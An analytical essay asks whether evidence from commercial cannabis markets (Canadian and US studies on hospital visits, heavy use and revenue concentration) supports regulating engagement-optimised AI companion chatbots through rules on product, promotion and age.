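# Regulating engagement-optimised AI companions: what commercial cannabis markets teach

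## The argument from legal cannabis to AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Millions of people use them, many companies tune them to keep users talking, and New York and California have passed laws specifically for them. Writers looking for a precedent have mostly turned to social media, but legal cannabis is another. Since 2012, when voters in Colorado and Washington legalised it, cannabis in much of the United States has gone from an illegal drug to a retail product with shops, brands and advertising, and researchers have tracked how people have used it since. How far that record can guide the regulation of chatbots depends on how alike the two products are, and on whether the harm from cannabis came from permitting its use or from the business of selling it.

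### AI companions and general assistants

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Some writers define the term more broadly. The AI researcher Robert Mahari told Lawfare that he counts any conversational system that replaces, or seems to replace, some aspect of a human relationship, including relationships with teachers and mentors as well as therapists and lovers. He added that nobody has fully settled the concept.

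Two of the best-known dedicated products are Replika, which grew out of an attempt to recreate a dead friend, and Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Character.AI had 20 million monthly users when The Economist published *A new industry of AI companions is emerging*. In *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein also names Meta, the owner of Facebook, as a seller. There are many smaller apps too. The app-tracking firm Appfigures counted at least 337 companion products earning revenue worldwide, according to the consumer group Public Citizen, and more than a third of them were released in 2025. People downloaded such products 118 million times in 2024. Appfigures projected revenue of only a little over $120 million, which suggests that most downloads never lead to a payment.

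A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a chatbot sold for many tasks, including writing, programming and looking things up. It can become a companion without any change to the product. The system that drafts a letter to a divorce lawyer will also discuss the divorce, at any hour and for as long as the user likes. In CTV News' *He was lonely after his marriage ended*, a man named Kitchen from Oyen, Alberta, described a similar shift. He came across a chatbot in 2024, when he had no friends or family nearby, and used it "more and more for counselling". He believes he would have taken his own life without it.

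He is only one user, and he is judging his own case. Evidence on how common such use is remains patchy. Pataranutaporn and Mahari, in *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, analysed a million ChatGPT interaction logs and found that sexual role-playing was the second most popular use. Public Citizen, which traces the finding to a 2024 paper, points out that OpenAI's policy prohibited erotic content, so these users had turned the assistant into a companion against the company's rules. The logs are too old to show what share of use this accounts for today.

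Figures for teenagers vary with the wording of the question. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* reports that nearly three in four American teenagers have used an AI companion and half use one regularly. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* reports that a third describe AI chatbots as sources of friendship or emotional support. The one-third figure is the better guide to companionship as defined above, since a teenager can try a chatbot once out of curiosity.

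Engagement optimisation means training, testing or designing a product to increase how long or how often people use it. For example, a company might give two groups of users different versions of a chatbot and keep the version that brings more people back the next day. Social networks use the same method to adjust which posts a person sees, but in a chatbot it can adjust the replies themselves, including their relationship-seeking, which is how much they invite closeness by expressing affection or a wish to keep talking.

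### Cannabis and its three legal states

Marijuana, the usual word in American law, generally means the leaves and flowers of the cannabis plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Status of Marijuana and the Policy Gap with States* (2026). Its main intoxicating compound is tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), and a product's potency is the share of THC in it. Shops sell dried flower, which people usually smoke, and concentrates, which producers make by extracting the plant's THC-rich resin. A recent Massachusetts ballot measure set the adult possession limit at one ounce of cannabis (about 28 grams) or 5 grams of concentrate, according to Cannabis Business Times' *55% of Massachusetts Voters Oppose Repealing Cannabis Laws*. Those limits equate a gram of concentrate with nearly six grams of flower, which gives a rough idea of the difference in strength.

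Governments have taken three legal approaches to cannabis. Where they ban it, possession is an offence. *Key Marijuana Policy Reform*, by MPP, a group that campaigns for legalisation, counts 19 states that still jail people for using cannabis. Where governments tolerate it, adults may possess or use it, or risk only a fine, but nobody may run a business selling it for recreational use. Washington, DC is the clearest American case. According to USAFacts' *How marijuana laws are different between states*, an adult there may possess two ounces, grow up to six plants and give away an ounce. Congress has so far prevented licensed shops. Where governments license its sale, companies may sell cannabis to any adult for profit.

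Legalisation removes the ban on adult possession and use, with or without a legal supply, whereas commercialisation is the growth of for-profit sale, with more shops and products, lower prices and more promotion. In November 2026, Massachusetts voted on a measure that would have kept legalisation but undone much of commercialisation. It would have repealed the laws that regulate and tax recreational sales, along with the right to grow at home, and left adults free to possess an ounce. The Rockefeller Institute's *Cannabis Policy in 2026* describes it as one of several attempts that year to dismantle state recreational markets. Voters rejected it (Angell 2026, *Massachusetts voters reject cannabis legalization rollback measure*).

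*Medical Marijuana State-by-State Overview* (Federation of State Medical Boards [FSMB], 2026) shows that 24 states and Washington, DC, had legalised recreational use by May 2026. Thirty-nine states permitted medical use, eight allowed only low-THC products for particular conditions, and three prohibited all use. The November elections changed little, according to *Results are in* (Jacobs, 2026).

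Federal law is stricter and is changing. Until April 2026 all marijuana sat in Schedule I, the most restrictive class of the Controlled Substances Act. On April 23 the Justice Department (2026) moved products approved by the Food and Drug Administration, and those under a state medical licence, to the less restrictive Schedule III. The order did not legalise cannabis or benefit recreational programmes, as the Rockefeller Institute's *The Realities of Rescheduling Medical Cannabis* notes. Selling recreational cannabis therefore remains a federal crime even in states that license it. A hearing on moving the remaining marijuana to Schedule III opened in the summer. In October the judge refused to reopen testimony, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). By November 6 the parties had filed their final briefs, as Angell (2026) reported in *DEA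 And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*. The next step is the judge's recommendation.

### The six premises

The comparison between cannabis and AI has appeared mainly in short commentary, and no published work seems to develop it into a full argument. The version below is reconstructed from drug-policy scholars' arguments about cannabis and other writers' arguments about AI companions.

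1. Selling for profit, more than permission to use, intensifies use.
2. Sellers depend on their heaviest users.
3. Sellers can make the product stronger.
4. Heavy use harms some people.
5. Rules on product, promotion and age can reduce that harm without a ban.
6. AI companions are like cannabis in the respects that matter to premises 1 to 5.

The conclusion is that governments have good reason to apply rules of this kind to companions while leaving adults free to use them.

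Jonathan Caulkins, a drug-policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, supplies the reasoning for premise 1 in the university's *Here's What Policymakers Need to Know About Drugs in 2025*. He argues that for-profit companies make money by promoting greater consumption, and points out that Americans trust the Red Cross with donated blood rather than having Microsoft or Exxon harvest and sell it. He would give cannabis "grudging toleration" but not an enthusiastic embrace. This argument about incentives cannot show how large the effect is. To measure that, researchers need places where possession became legal at a different time from when most legal shops opened, as in Ontario, Canada. If permission alone turned out to intensify use, rules aimed at sellers would miss the cause, and a legislator worried about heavy use would have to choose between a ban and leaving the market alone.

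Premises 2 and 4 matter most in combination. Researchers usually define a heavy cannabis user as someone who uses it on 21 or more days a month. This group is large in the United States, where Caulkins and Humphreys write that daily cannabis use overtook daily drinking in 2022. Companions have no agreed cut-off, and each study sets its own. Heavy use is not the same as harm, but if a company earns most of its revenue from heavy users, and the people at risk are among them, it loses money whenever it helps those people cut down. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), Bernstein's proposal to regulate companions through public-health law, points out that a company also loses users if it offers a safer, less addictive companion and its rivals do not.

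For cannabis, "stronger" means more THC, but a companion has no active ingredient. Premise 3 carries over only if some other property, perhaps relationship-seeking or the memory of past conversations, raises use in a comparable way and a company can increase it. If no such property exists, regulators would have no strength to cap, although marketing restrictions and age limits could still be worth having.

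Premise 5 covers several different rules, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. Pérez-Dávila, Iliff and Hahn (2026) similarly describe legalisation as a bundle of design choices in *A policy playbook for building and fixing adult-use cannabis markets*. They believe that a well-designed legal market can reduce harm without leaving a criminal economy beside it, but many existing markets fall short of this.

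Premise 6 is the most open to objection. AI companions arrived as commercial products, without an earlier ban or period of toleration, so nobody can observe a population that was allowed to use them while no industry sold them. The closest thing to a home grower is someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer, and such people are probably too unusual to serve as a comparison group. A company can also change how a chatbot behaves for every user overnight, whereas it cannot change cannabis it has already sold. This makes premise 3 easier to believe and gives a regulator a single place to intervene, but it also means that a product can pass a test one month and behave differently the next. Pataranutaporn and Mahari acknowledge that for many people the alternative to an AI relationship is "nothing at all", so a rule that reduces use will take a benefit away from them.

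### Who has drawn which comparison

The longest published comparison of the two industries is probably *Notes From the Other New Industry*, which appeared in the cannabis trade magazine mg Magazine on April 20, 2026. Anthropic's chatbot Claude generated the text at the editor's invitation. According to the piece, both industries sell something with powerful effects on people, under rules written by people who do not fully understand the product, and AI is now where cannabis was around 2015, with plenty of capital and the consequences still to come. The piece covers the AI industry in general, with much on access to banks, but does not discuss companions or offer data. *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) is closer to the subject, comparing the chatbot business with drug cartels that hook customers young. Because cartels are criminal, the comparison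 is of little use for regulating a lawful seller.

Caulkins, Keith Humphreys of Stanford and Beau Kilmer of the research organisation RAND have all written at length on cannabis markets, which makes them the scholars best placed to compare those markets with AI companions. Searches found nothing by them on AI companions. RAND's *Jonathan P. Caulkins — Publications* lists work on opioids, heroin and, in 2026, cannabis policy in Indiana. The lack of published work on AI companions doesn't show what they think of the comparison, but nobody with their knowledge of the cannabis evidence appears to have tested it in public.

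The historian David Courtwright coined the term "limbic capitalism" for an economic system in which industries exploit the brain's limbic system, the seat of emotion, motivation and memory, to drive overconsumption. The chapter published as *Limbic Capitalism Has Been Driving Addiction for Hundreds of Years* applies the idea to gambling machines. In 1984 a Las Vegas casino, the Four Queens, installed slot machines with microprocessors, which allowed ten times as many stops on each reel and hence larger possible jackpots. Revenues doubled. About 10 percent of gamblers supplied 80 to 90 percent of the take, so anything that sped up or extended play among regulars was profitable. Premises 2 and 3 held here for a product with no chemical in it, which is the best reason to think they might hold for software. Jon Haidt and Zach Rausch, who introduce the chapter, extend the idea to AI; Courtwright's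 own text deals with slot machines, games and smartphones.

Courtwright also gives a reason for caution. He writes that internet addicts resemble food addicts more than drug addicts, because people in developed countries can hardly avoid going online. Therapists therefore aim for controlled use, and for abstinence only from the problem applications. A dedicated companion app is easy enough to delete, but someone who confides in the same assistant they need at work can't easily give it up, just as an overeater can't give up food.

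Pataranutaporn and Mahari, who use the phrase "addictive intelligence", think public worry about AI has concentrated on systems escaping control and neglected systems that seduce. They describe a companion as both superior and submissive, because it draws on the whole of human culture and defers to the user. They doubt that a lonely person can meaningfully consent to such a relationship. They go no further than proposing a new field of research across technology, psychology and law and raising the possibility of new approaches to regulation. Their argument bears on premises 3 and 4 but does not settle which rules would work.

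Social media is the most common precedent. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, draws on his time at Twitter, where he co-founded the team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. Platforms gave outside researchers access to their data only at their own discretion, and could withdraw it. Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, is less hopeful about legislation. Age restrictions would apply to companions, but the technology for enforcing them limits their effect. Wu expects antitrust cases and litigation to do more against addictive design than statutes, whose impact remains uncertain.

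Other writers use comparisons other than cannabis. OSNews' *Will AI chatbots be the tobacco of the future?* makes the tobacco comparison in its headline and tells the story of an Amsterdam consultant who put €100,000 into a business founded on a delusion after he started using ChatGPT. Stansbury's *The age of AI companionship is here* (2026) bases its argument on the ages at which Americans may drive, buy tobacco and drink. AIBM's *Synthetic companions, real risks* compares companions to painkillers, which bring relief but can also create dependence. Unlike the tobacco comparison, this one reflects that the people who gain most from a companion may be the same people it puts at risk.

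Lawyers have tended to ask which existing body of law fits. Clare Huntington of Columbia argues from family law, which already intervenes when one party holds too much power over another or a child needs protection. According to Columbia University, she sees a companion as a new kind of relationship and thinks that treating it only as a product or service is the wrong starting point. The Regulatory Review surveys proposals to hold companies liable for defective design, to treat therapy chatbots as medical devices and to license AI engineers. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) comes closest to premise 1. It calls for a legal line between commercial and non-commercial conversation, and a ban on undisclosed promotion inside intimate exchanges.

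Several of these precedents fit AI companions better than cannabis does. Social media is closer in technology, and family law explains attachment better. But neither lets us separate the effect of permitting something from the effect of an industry selling it, because social media was commercial from early on and family law has no industry behind it. Alcohol has gone through prohibition, state monopoly and open sale, but much of that history is old. Neighbouring places have recently had all three regimes for cannabis at the same time.

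## Permission to use and permission to sell for profit

Canada provides the best test of premise 1, that selling for profit intensifies use more than permission does. It legalised cannabis in October 2018 but kept shops and products scarce until early 2020, when both expanded quickly.

### Canada's two steps

The federal law let each province set its own rules for selling cannabis, and Ontario started cautiously. For the first six months adults could buy only from a government website, and the province then allowed fewer than 70 shops for more than 14 million people. The shops sold only dried flower and oils until January 2020, when they added edibles, drinks and concentrates. In April 2020 the province lifted its limit on the number of shops. By June 2021 Ontario had 826, and monthly legal sales had tripled in 14 months to CA$9.60 for each resident aged 15 or over.

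Researchers have treated these dates as breaks in an interrupted time series. They estimate an outcome's trend before a policy change, project it forward, and check whether later figures jump away from the projection or climb at a different rate.

Daniel Myran, who teaches family medicine at the University of Ottawa, has led much of this work. In *Changes in Emergency Department Visits for Cannabis Hyperemesis Syndrome*, Myran, Roberts and colleagues (2022) counted emergency visits in Ontario for this syndrome, which causes repeated vomiting and abdominal pain in people who persistently use strong cannabis. This measure suits premise 1 well because it tracks intensive use more closely than it tracks the number of people who have tried the drug.

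Between January 2014 and June 2021 the team found 12,866 such visits by 8,140 people. The monthly rate rose 13-fold, from 0.26 to 3.40 per 100,000 residents, but much of that growth came before legalisation. The rate had already reached 1.16 in September 2018, the last full month of prohibition, and was 1.38 after 17 months of legal use and restricted sale. That was 17 percent below the earlier trend, a gap small enough to be chance. Visits jumped by about half when the market expanded. Sixteen months later they were 32 percent above what the restricted phase's trend predicted, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 7 to 63 percent. The relevant estimate for premise 1 is this 32 percent difference, which is much smaller than the 13-fold rise.

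The share of patients who returned with the same complaint within six months also rose, from 12.8 percent before legalisation to 21.9 percent in the commercial phase.

The 32 percent figure depends on the baseline. Myran and colleagues compared the commercial phase with the restricted phase, when growth had slowed. Before legalisation, visits were growing by about 3 percent a month. At that pace, they would have reached about 3.1 per 100,000 by June 2021, not far below the actual 3.40. That projection is probably too high, because growth of 3 percent a month can't continue indefinitely. Even so, although visits grew faster after the commercial market opened than while sale was restricted, it is not clear that the commercial market did worse than continued prohibition would have done.

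### Hospital admissions and road injuries

*Changes in Cannabis-Attributable Hospitalizations Following Nonmedical Cannabis Legalization in Canada* (Myran, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2023) covers the four largest provinces, with 26.9 million people aged 15 or over. There were 105,203 hospital admissions due to cannabis between January 2015 and March 2021, and the monthly rate rose 1.62-fold over that period, from 3.99 to 6.46 per 100,000. The rate was rising by 0.04 a month before legalisation, then declined slightly in the restricted phase. It jumped by 0.83 when the market expanded, and then levelled off.

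The decline may be due more to limited supply than to careful regulation. Myran and colleagues point to national shortages of legal cannabis, and to illegal dispensaries that closed while their owners tried to open legal ones. This explanation is still consistent with a link between availability and harm, but no government could plan to reproduce those conditions.

The evidence from the provinces for premise 1 is mixed. Alberta let shops multiply from the start, and it was the only province where the growth in admissions did not slow significantly in the first phase. Quebec had the fewest shops per person and kept edibles, vape pens and concentrates off sale, and it was the only province without a significant jump in admissions per resident when the other markets expanded. But Quebec's jump was the largest of the four as a share of all hospital admissions. The pandemic may explain the discrepancy,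 because it kept many other patients out of hospital. Even so, the Quebec result is weak evidence, since it reverses with the choice of denominator.

The work on traffic injuries is the weakest of the three. *Cannabis-Involved Traffic Injury Emergency Department Visits After Cannabis Legalization and Commercialization* (Myran, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2023) covers 947,604 emergency visits in Ontario from 2010 to 2021. Staff recorded cannabis in only 426 of them. The share rose from 0.18 to 1.01 per 1,000 visits, while alcohol's share barely moved, from 8.03 to 8.79. After adjustment for season and the long-run trend, cannabis involvement in the commercial phase was 53 percent above the level before legalisation, but the confidence interval ran from a 1 percent fall to a 136 percent rise. For motor vehicle injuries alone, the increase was 74 percent and statistically significant. Alcohol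 involvement in those injuries, which the team used as a control, rose by 32 percent, so part of the increase probably has nothing to do with cannabis shops.

### The pandemic and other explanations

Ontario lifted its limit on shops within weeks of the first COVID-19 lockdowns, and no analysis of Ontario alone can fully separate their effects. Myran and colleagues argue that the market still contributed. Emergency visits for hyperemesis rose faster than those for mental health or for substance use in general, which would be unexpected if pandemic stress were the whole cause. They also rose by 60 percent among people aged 19 to 24, who could buy cannabis legally, but not among those aged 15 to 18, who could not, although both groups lived through the same lockdowns.

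The age comparison is suggestive but not decisive. The interval for teenagers runs from a 58 percent fall to a 45 percent rise, so the data can't exclude a substantial increase. Visits didn't rise among adults over 45 either, though they could buy as freely as younger adults. The timing also fits poorly with shops as the cause. Shops opened gradually over more than a year, yet visits jumped at once in the spring of 2020 and afterwards grew no faster than before. A sudden shock, such as lockdown or the arrival of stronger products that January, would produce that pattern. If the stronger products caused the jump, they would matter more than the shops.

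In the hospital study, Myran's team tested moving the start of the commercial phase back to January 2020, before the emergency. The jump in admissions halved and the climb after it became steeper, which they take as a sign that admissions were already rising before the pandemic. But only two months in that window came before March, so the later months largely determine the result.

A comparison between provinces deals with the pandemic better, because lockdowns reached all of them. *Legalizing Youth-Friendly Cannabis Edibles and Extracts and Adolescent Cannabis Use*, a 2025 study, compares teenagers in Quebec with those in provinces that allowed the new products. It reports that past-year cannabis use rose by 3.8 percentage points more in those provinces than in Quebec, and use of edibles by 3.4 points more. But smoking also rose by 4.4 points more, though Quebec sold dried flower like everywhere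 else, and vaping showed no significant difference, though Quebec had banned vape pens. Something besides the new products must separate Quebec from the other provinces. The study also measures how many teenagers use cannabis, whereas premise 1 is about how intensively people use it.

Cannabis use was rising long before legalisation. *Trends in cannabis-attributable hospitalizations and emergency department visits* reports that cannabis-attributable hospital admissions across Canada grew by 120 percent between 2007 and 2020. An interrupted time series allows for a steady trend, but part of the period before legalisation was already commercial. The federal government promised legalisation in December 2015, and unlicensed dispensaries and online sellers spread soon afterwards. The growth in those years is therefore weaker evidence against premise 1 than it first appears.

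Changes in diagnosis are harder to rule out. Hyperemesis has no diagnostic code of its own, so the researchers counted visits where a doctor recorded vomiting as the main problem and cannabis as a contributing one. That count can rise because doctors ask about cannabis more often. The share of these visits that led to admission fell from 11.4 to 6.9 percent, as it would if doctors were recognising milder cases, though triage scores hardly changed. Myran argues that legalisation in 2018 should have made patients franker and doctors more alert, but hyperemesis visits did not jump then.

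A separate team, Kim, Chum and colleagues (2022), found a more mixed pattern in *Associations between recreational cannabis legalization and cannabis-related emergency department visits*. They followed 14.9 million Ontario adults and counted visits for any cannabis-related diagnosis. Visits jumped at legalisation by 34 percent among women aged 45 to 64 and by 20 percent among men of the same age. Visits among young adults did not jump significantly until the market expanded, when they rose by 30 percent among men aged 18 to 24 and 52 percent among women of that age. The middle-aged groups started from very low rates, so they add few visits to the total, but permission (with a small legal supply) still had some effect on some people.

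The Canadian data don't isolate the effect of the profit motive either, because Ontario changed the number of shops, the range of products and their strength within months. A public monopoly that opened 826 shops with the same stock might have produced the same result. Comparing Ontario with Quebec's government-run shops doesn't settle the question by itself, because Quebec's shops are also fewer and sell less.

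### Evidence on psychosis

Severe mental illness takes years to develop and diagnose, so the effects of a market that expanded in 2020 are only now becoming measurable. *Associations Between Canada's Cannabis Legalization and Emergency Department Presentations* found that emergency visits for cannabis-induced psychosis in Ontario and Alberta doubled between April 2015 and December 2019, with no abrupt increase at legalisation, but its data end just before the expansion. A review, *Cannabis, psychosis, and violence*, cites a rise of about 40 percent in such visits during the commercial phase, with the largest increases at ages 19 to 24. These findings match the pattern for hyperemesis, and the pandemic again makes it hard to establish what caused the later rise.

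The pattern does not appear for schizophrenia. In *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder*, Myran, Pugliese and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of new cases in Ontario that would not have occurred without cannabis use serious enough to need hospital care. They multiplied the proportion of new patients with a history of such care by (HR − 1)/HR, where HR is how many times higher the rate of schizophrenia is among people with that history. The share rose steadily from 3.7 percent before 2015 to 10.3 percent after legalisation, and the rise did not accelerate when the law changed. The formula assumes that cannabis causes the extra risk, and the team warn against taking the 10 percent literally. They treated everything after October 2018 as a single period, so they did not test commercialisation separately, and they acknowledge that their data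 captured it poorly.

Myran has since worked on a study of 12 million Ontarians, published in February 2026. New diagnoses of psychotic disorders at ages 14 to 20 rose by 60 percent, according to the University of Ottawa. The increase began with people born in the 1980s, many of whom reached adulthood well before legal shops existed. Myran says the cause is unknown and there is probably more than one.

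### Evidence from the United States

American states offer more comparisons, though few are as clean as Canada's. In *Use of Tobacco and Cannabis Following State-Level Cannabis Legalization*, Hyatt, Overhage and Cook (2025) followed 55,406 people in a national survey and compared states that had and had not legalised cannabis. Cannabis use rose after legalisation, an increase Hyatt equates to seven or eight million more users, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that it rose faster once dispensaries opened. This supports premise 1, but again it concerns the number of users.

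On its face, the most direct evidence against premise 1 comes from California. In *Changes in adult cannabis use patterns following retail availability in California* (2026), Corroon, Bandoli and Grant analysed interviews with 178,836 adults from 2017, when possession was legal but recreational shops had not opened, to 2024. The proportion using cannabis and the number of days on which they used it stayed largely stable. However, California had already had a large medical market with its own dispensaries for years, so opening recreational shops changed less there than in Ontario. A count of days would also miss people who moved to stronger products or used more in a day.

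Virginia would make a good test of permission alone, since it legalised possession in 2021 without allowing shops. However, the available study, *Changes in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence After Passing a Recreational Cannabis Legalization Law*, measured cigarette smoking and offers only anecdotes about cannabis. Washington, DC, where use is legal but shops are not, is more informative on price. *High stakes* reports that the median illegal price there was the highest in the data, and that illegal cannabis cost about 20 percent less in states with recreational dispensaries than in states without them. Lower prices are one way legal sales could intensify use when permission alone would not.

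Few studies have a proper comparison region. *A quantitative projection of the net health effects of cannabis legalization*, a 2025 paper on Germany, cites a review that excluded simple before-and-after designs and was left with three studies showing more hospital admissions for cannabis use disorder. Some of their comparison areas were in the same state but had no cannabis shops, which is the contrast premise 1 requires.

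### Whether early patterns predict later ones

Jeffrey Singer, a physician at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the early years of legal cannabis are a poor guide to the future. He was responding to research in *JAMA Psychiatry* that, according to the Cato Institute's *Cato Scholar Statement* (2026), found cannabis use disorder rising between 2021 and 2024, from 7.3 to 9.3 percent of men and from 4.5 to 5.6 percent of women. In *Reports of Increases in Problematic Cannabis Use Don’t Mean We Should Return*, Singer (2026) accepts that use rises when a drug becomes legal, but argues that people then learn their limits and norms develop. After Prohibition ended in 1933, drinking rose for decades, peaked around 1981 and then declined. The share of people who drink is now the lowest Gallup has found since it began asking in 1939.

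The best reply to his example is that drinking took nearly half a century to start falling, and a great many people drank themselves ill in the meantime. Norms were not the only cause of the decline, since states also raised the drinking age to 21 and toughened their drunk-driving laws in the 1980s. If cannabis follows alcohol, rules on sellers would do most good in the early decades. Singer is arguing against a return to prohibition, which premise 1 does not recommend. He would ban sales to minors, and he thinks high-potency products deserve particular attention.

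He also has evidence from Ontario. McDonald, Doggett and colleagues (2025), in *Cannabis Use and Misuse Following Recreational Cannabis Legalization*, sent questionnaires every six months to 1,428 adults recruited through a hospital in Hamilton, from the month before legalisation until October 2023. The share of days on which they used cannabis rose by 1.75 percentage points over five years. Scores on a 32-point scale of misuse fell by 0.4 points, and people who had used daily before legalisation cut down most. If commercial sale made existing users heavier users, the effect should have appeared in this study.

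The study has no comparison region, and its participants aged five years, which normally reduces problem use. Participants who started at the top of a scale could also only move down. Misuse rose slightly among people who had not used cannabis before, the group a new market would recruit from. The sample is also too small to contain many of the people Myran counted. Hyperemesis sent about one Ontario resident in 1,800 to an emergency department over seven and a half years, so a group of 1,428 would on average contain fewer than one such patient. Average use can therefore hold steady while a small group of very heavy users gets worse.

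Misuse scores in the Hamilton data fell sharply between April and October 2020, just when hyperemesis visits jumped. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that lockdown led cannabis users in general to use more heavily, so in this respect the data support Myran.

### The missing baseline for AI companions

For hyperemesis, Myran's team had 57 months of records from before legalisation, a public insurance system that covers almost every resident, and a code that doctors enter when cannabis contributes to a visit. No comparable records exist for AI companions. They were commercial almost from the start, so researchers have no earlier period from which to project a trend. Hospitals have no established code for harm involving a chatbot. AI companions also have no equivalent of Ontario's restricted phase, because an app store can offer a new companion to every phone owner on the day of its release.

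A plot of hours of companion use over the past few years will show a rise, but novelty, better models and engagement optimisation would all increase use over that period, making their effects hard to separate. The Ontario researchers had a similar problem after March 2020, but they at least had data on visits from before both the pandemic and the shops. Companions have no comparable earlier period.

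Some changes during the commercial period happen on specific dates, such as when New York's and California's companion laws take effect or when companies change how their chatbots behave. An interrupted time series around such a date would show how a law or an update affects a product already on sale. That would be valuable for premise 5, but not for premise 1.

AI companions can be tested in a randomised trial, whereas no one could have assigned half of Ontario at random to live without cannabis shops. A company that already tests versions on its users could spend several months comparing a companion tuned for engagement with the same model untuned. A university could run the same trial with a freely available model and no commercial stake in the outcome. Comparing an optimised product with an unoptimised one is closer to what a regulator of companions would control than comparing permission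 with sale. The trial would need to run long enough for heavy use to develop, and to report the heaviest users separately, since the Hamilton study shows how little an average can reveal about them. Companies probably hold much of the relevant data from their own tests, and a law could compel them to share it.

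## Revenue from the heaviest users

Premise 2 is that sellers depend on their heaviest users. The evidence for cannabis is strong, although one prominent statistic has no clear source. For AI companions, whether the premise holds depends on how a company charges, because every message costs the company money to produce and may bring in no revenue.

### How many people use cannabis heavily

Jonathan Caulkins compared 27 national surveys with 1.6 million participants in *Changes in self-reported cannabis use in the United States* (2024). Reported use reached its lowest point in 1992, recovered somewhat by 2008 and then rose steeply. In 1992, about 0.9 million Americans used cannabis daily or nearly so, while 8.9 million drank that often. By 2022, there were 17.7 million daily or near-daily cannabis users and 14.7 million daily or near-daily drinkers. Many more people drink than use cannabis,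 but the median drinker in 2022 drank on four or five days a month, while the median cannabis user reported using it on 15 or 16. Daily or near-daily users made up 42.3 percent of people who had used cannabis in the past month, compared with 10.9 percent for alcohol.

Between 2008 and 2022, the proportion of Americans who used cannabis in a given year rose by 120 percent, and days of use per head of population rose by 218 percent. Legal and illegal sellers therefore gained more customers, and the average customer used cannabis on about 45 percent more days.

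Caulkins did not try to establish why cannabis use rose. In Carnegie Mellon University's *New Study Highlights Significant Increases in Cannabis Use in US*, he allows that policy and use may both have followed a change in attitudes. The surveys also rely on self-reports, and people may admit to cannabis use more readily once it is legal. That would explain a rise in the number of users more easily than a rise in the days of use each one reports.

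*It's Time for America to Admit That It Has a Marijuana Problem* (2026), a New York Times editorial that calls for higher taxes and a limit on potency, charts his tabulation of the 2023 survey. About 18 million people used cannabis on 21 or more days a month (the heavy users), 15 million on 4 to 20 days and 11 million on 3 or fewer. If every heavy user had used on exactly 21 days, and everyone else on the most days their group allows, heavy users would account for 53 percent of all days of use. If heavy users had used every day, and everyone else on the fewest days their group allows, the share would be 88 percent. Steven Davenport and Caulkins estimated a share within this range, 68 percent, from surveys between 2002 and 2013, according to CADCA's *Study Explores Evolution of U.S. Marijuana Market* (2016).

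It is less clear that legal shops have concentrated use among the heaviest users. In California, Corroon and colleagues found that the share of past-month users who used on 20 or more days was 34.8 percent in 2019 and 36.9 percent in 2024, a difference small enough to be chance. In a Canadian survey cited in *An overview of select cannabis use and supply indicators pre- and post-legalization*, heavy users made up about a quarter of past-year users each year from 2018 to 2020. In a second Canadian survey, heavy use rose from 5.9 to 7.9 percent of all respondents between 2018 and late 2020, but the number of users also grew.

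Heavy use also rose in Australia, which had no recreational shops in this period. According to *Sociodemographic Trends in Daily, Weekly and Less Than Weekly Cannabis Use*, between 1.25 and 1.67 percent of Australians used cannabis daily from 2001 to 2019. Daily use rose to 2.17 percent in 2022–23, while less frequent use hardly changed. So illegal dealers also depend on heavy users for revenue. When sales are legal, the companies that depend on these users can advertise, develop new products and lobby legislators.

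### From days of use to sales

Counting days of use understates how much heavy users buy, because they also consume more per day. Burns, Caulkins and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* with a web survey in seven European countries. To help people judge how much they used, the survey showed pictures of cannabis amounts beside a ruler and a credit card. Among the 2,530 people who gave usable answers, those who used on more days also consumed more grams per day. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey can't show how common heavy use is, but American and Canadian data show the same correlation.

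Daily users made up 16 percent of Australia's cannabis users but consumed 81 to 85 percent of the country's cannabis from 2007 to 2016, according to Medical Xpress' *Daily users account for over 80% of all cannabis consumed in Australia* (2020). Daily and weekly users together consumed 98 percent.

To see how the two effects combine, suppose a shop has 100 customers. Twenty use 1.5 grams a day on 30 days a month, and 80 use 0.3 grams a day on 3 days a month. The 20 heavy users buy 900 grams a month and the 80 light users buy 72, so a fifth of the customers buy 93 percent of the cannabis. They account for only 71 percent of the days of use, close to the American estimate of 68 percent. If the heavy users cut down by a third, the shop would lose 300 grams of monthly sales, more than four times what all the light users buy. Heavy users' share of revenue would be somewhat below 93 percent if,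 as seems likely, people who buy in quantity pay less per gram.

The best-known revenue figure comes from the Times editorial, which attributes more than half of industry sales to the "roughly 20 percent of customers known as heavy users." The editorial board names no source in the text, and the nearest link appears to lead to the newspaper's own January 2025 report on health claims for THC. The closest published match is the "80/20 rule" in a set of slides by Caulkins (2013), *Observations About Marijuana Demand and Production Economies*, under which the one in five past-year users who consume on more than 20 days a month account for about 80 percent of consumption. If that is where the 20 percent comes from, it is a share of all past-year users more than a decade ago, including people who tried cannabis only once. In 2023, heavy users made up about 41 percent of people who had used in the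 past month.

The trade publication MJBizDaily gives a still higher figure in *Industry experts advise catering to frequent marijuana users*, where roughly three-quarters of consumers use cannabis five or more times a week. Surveys of a shop's regular customers find more heavy users than surveys of households. The editorial's "more than half of sales" is therefore safe, and probably too low, but its "20 percent" wrongly suggests a small fringe. Heavy users are a large part of the ordinary clientele, and industry experts advise retailers to offer them more variety and competitive prices.

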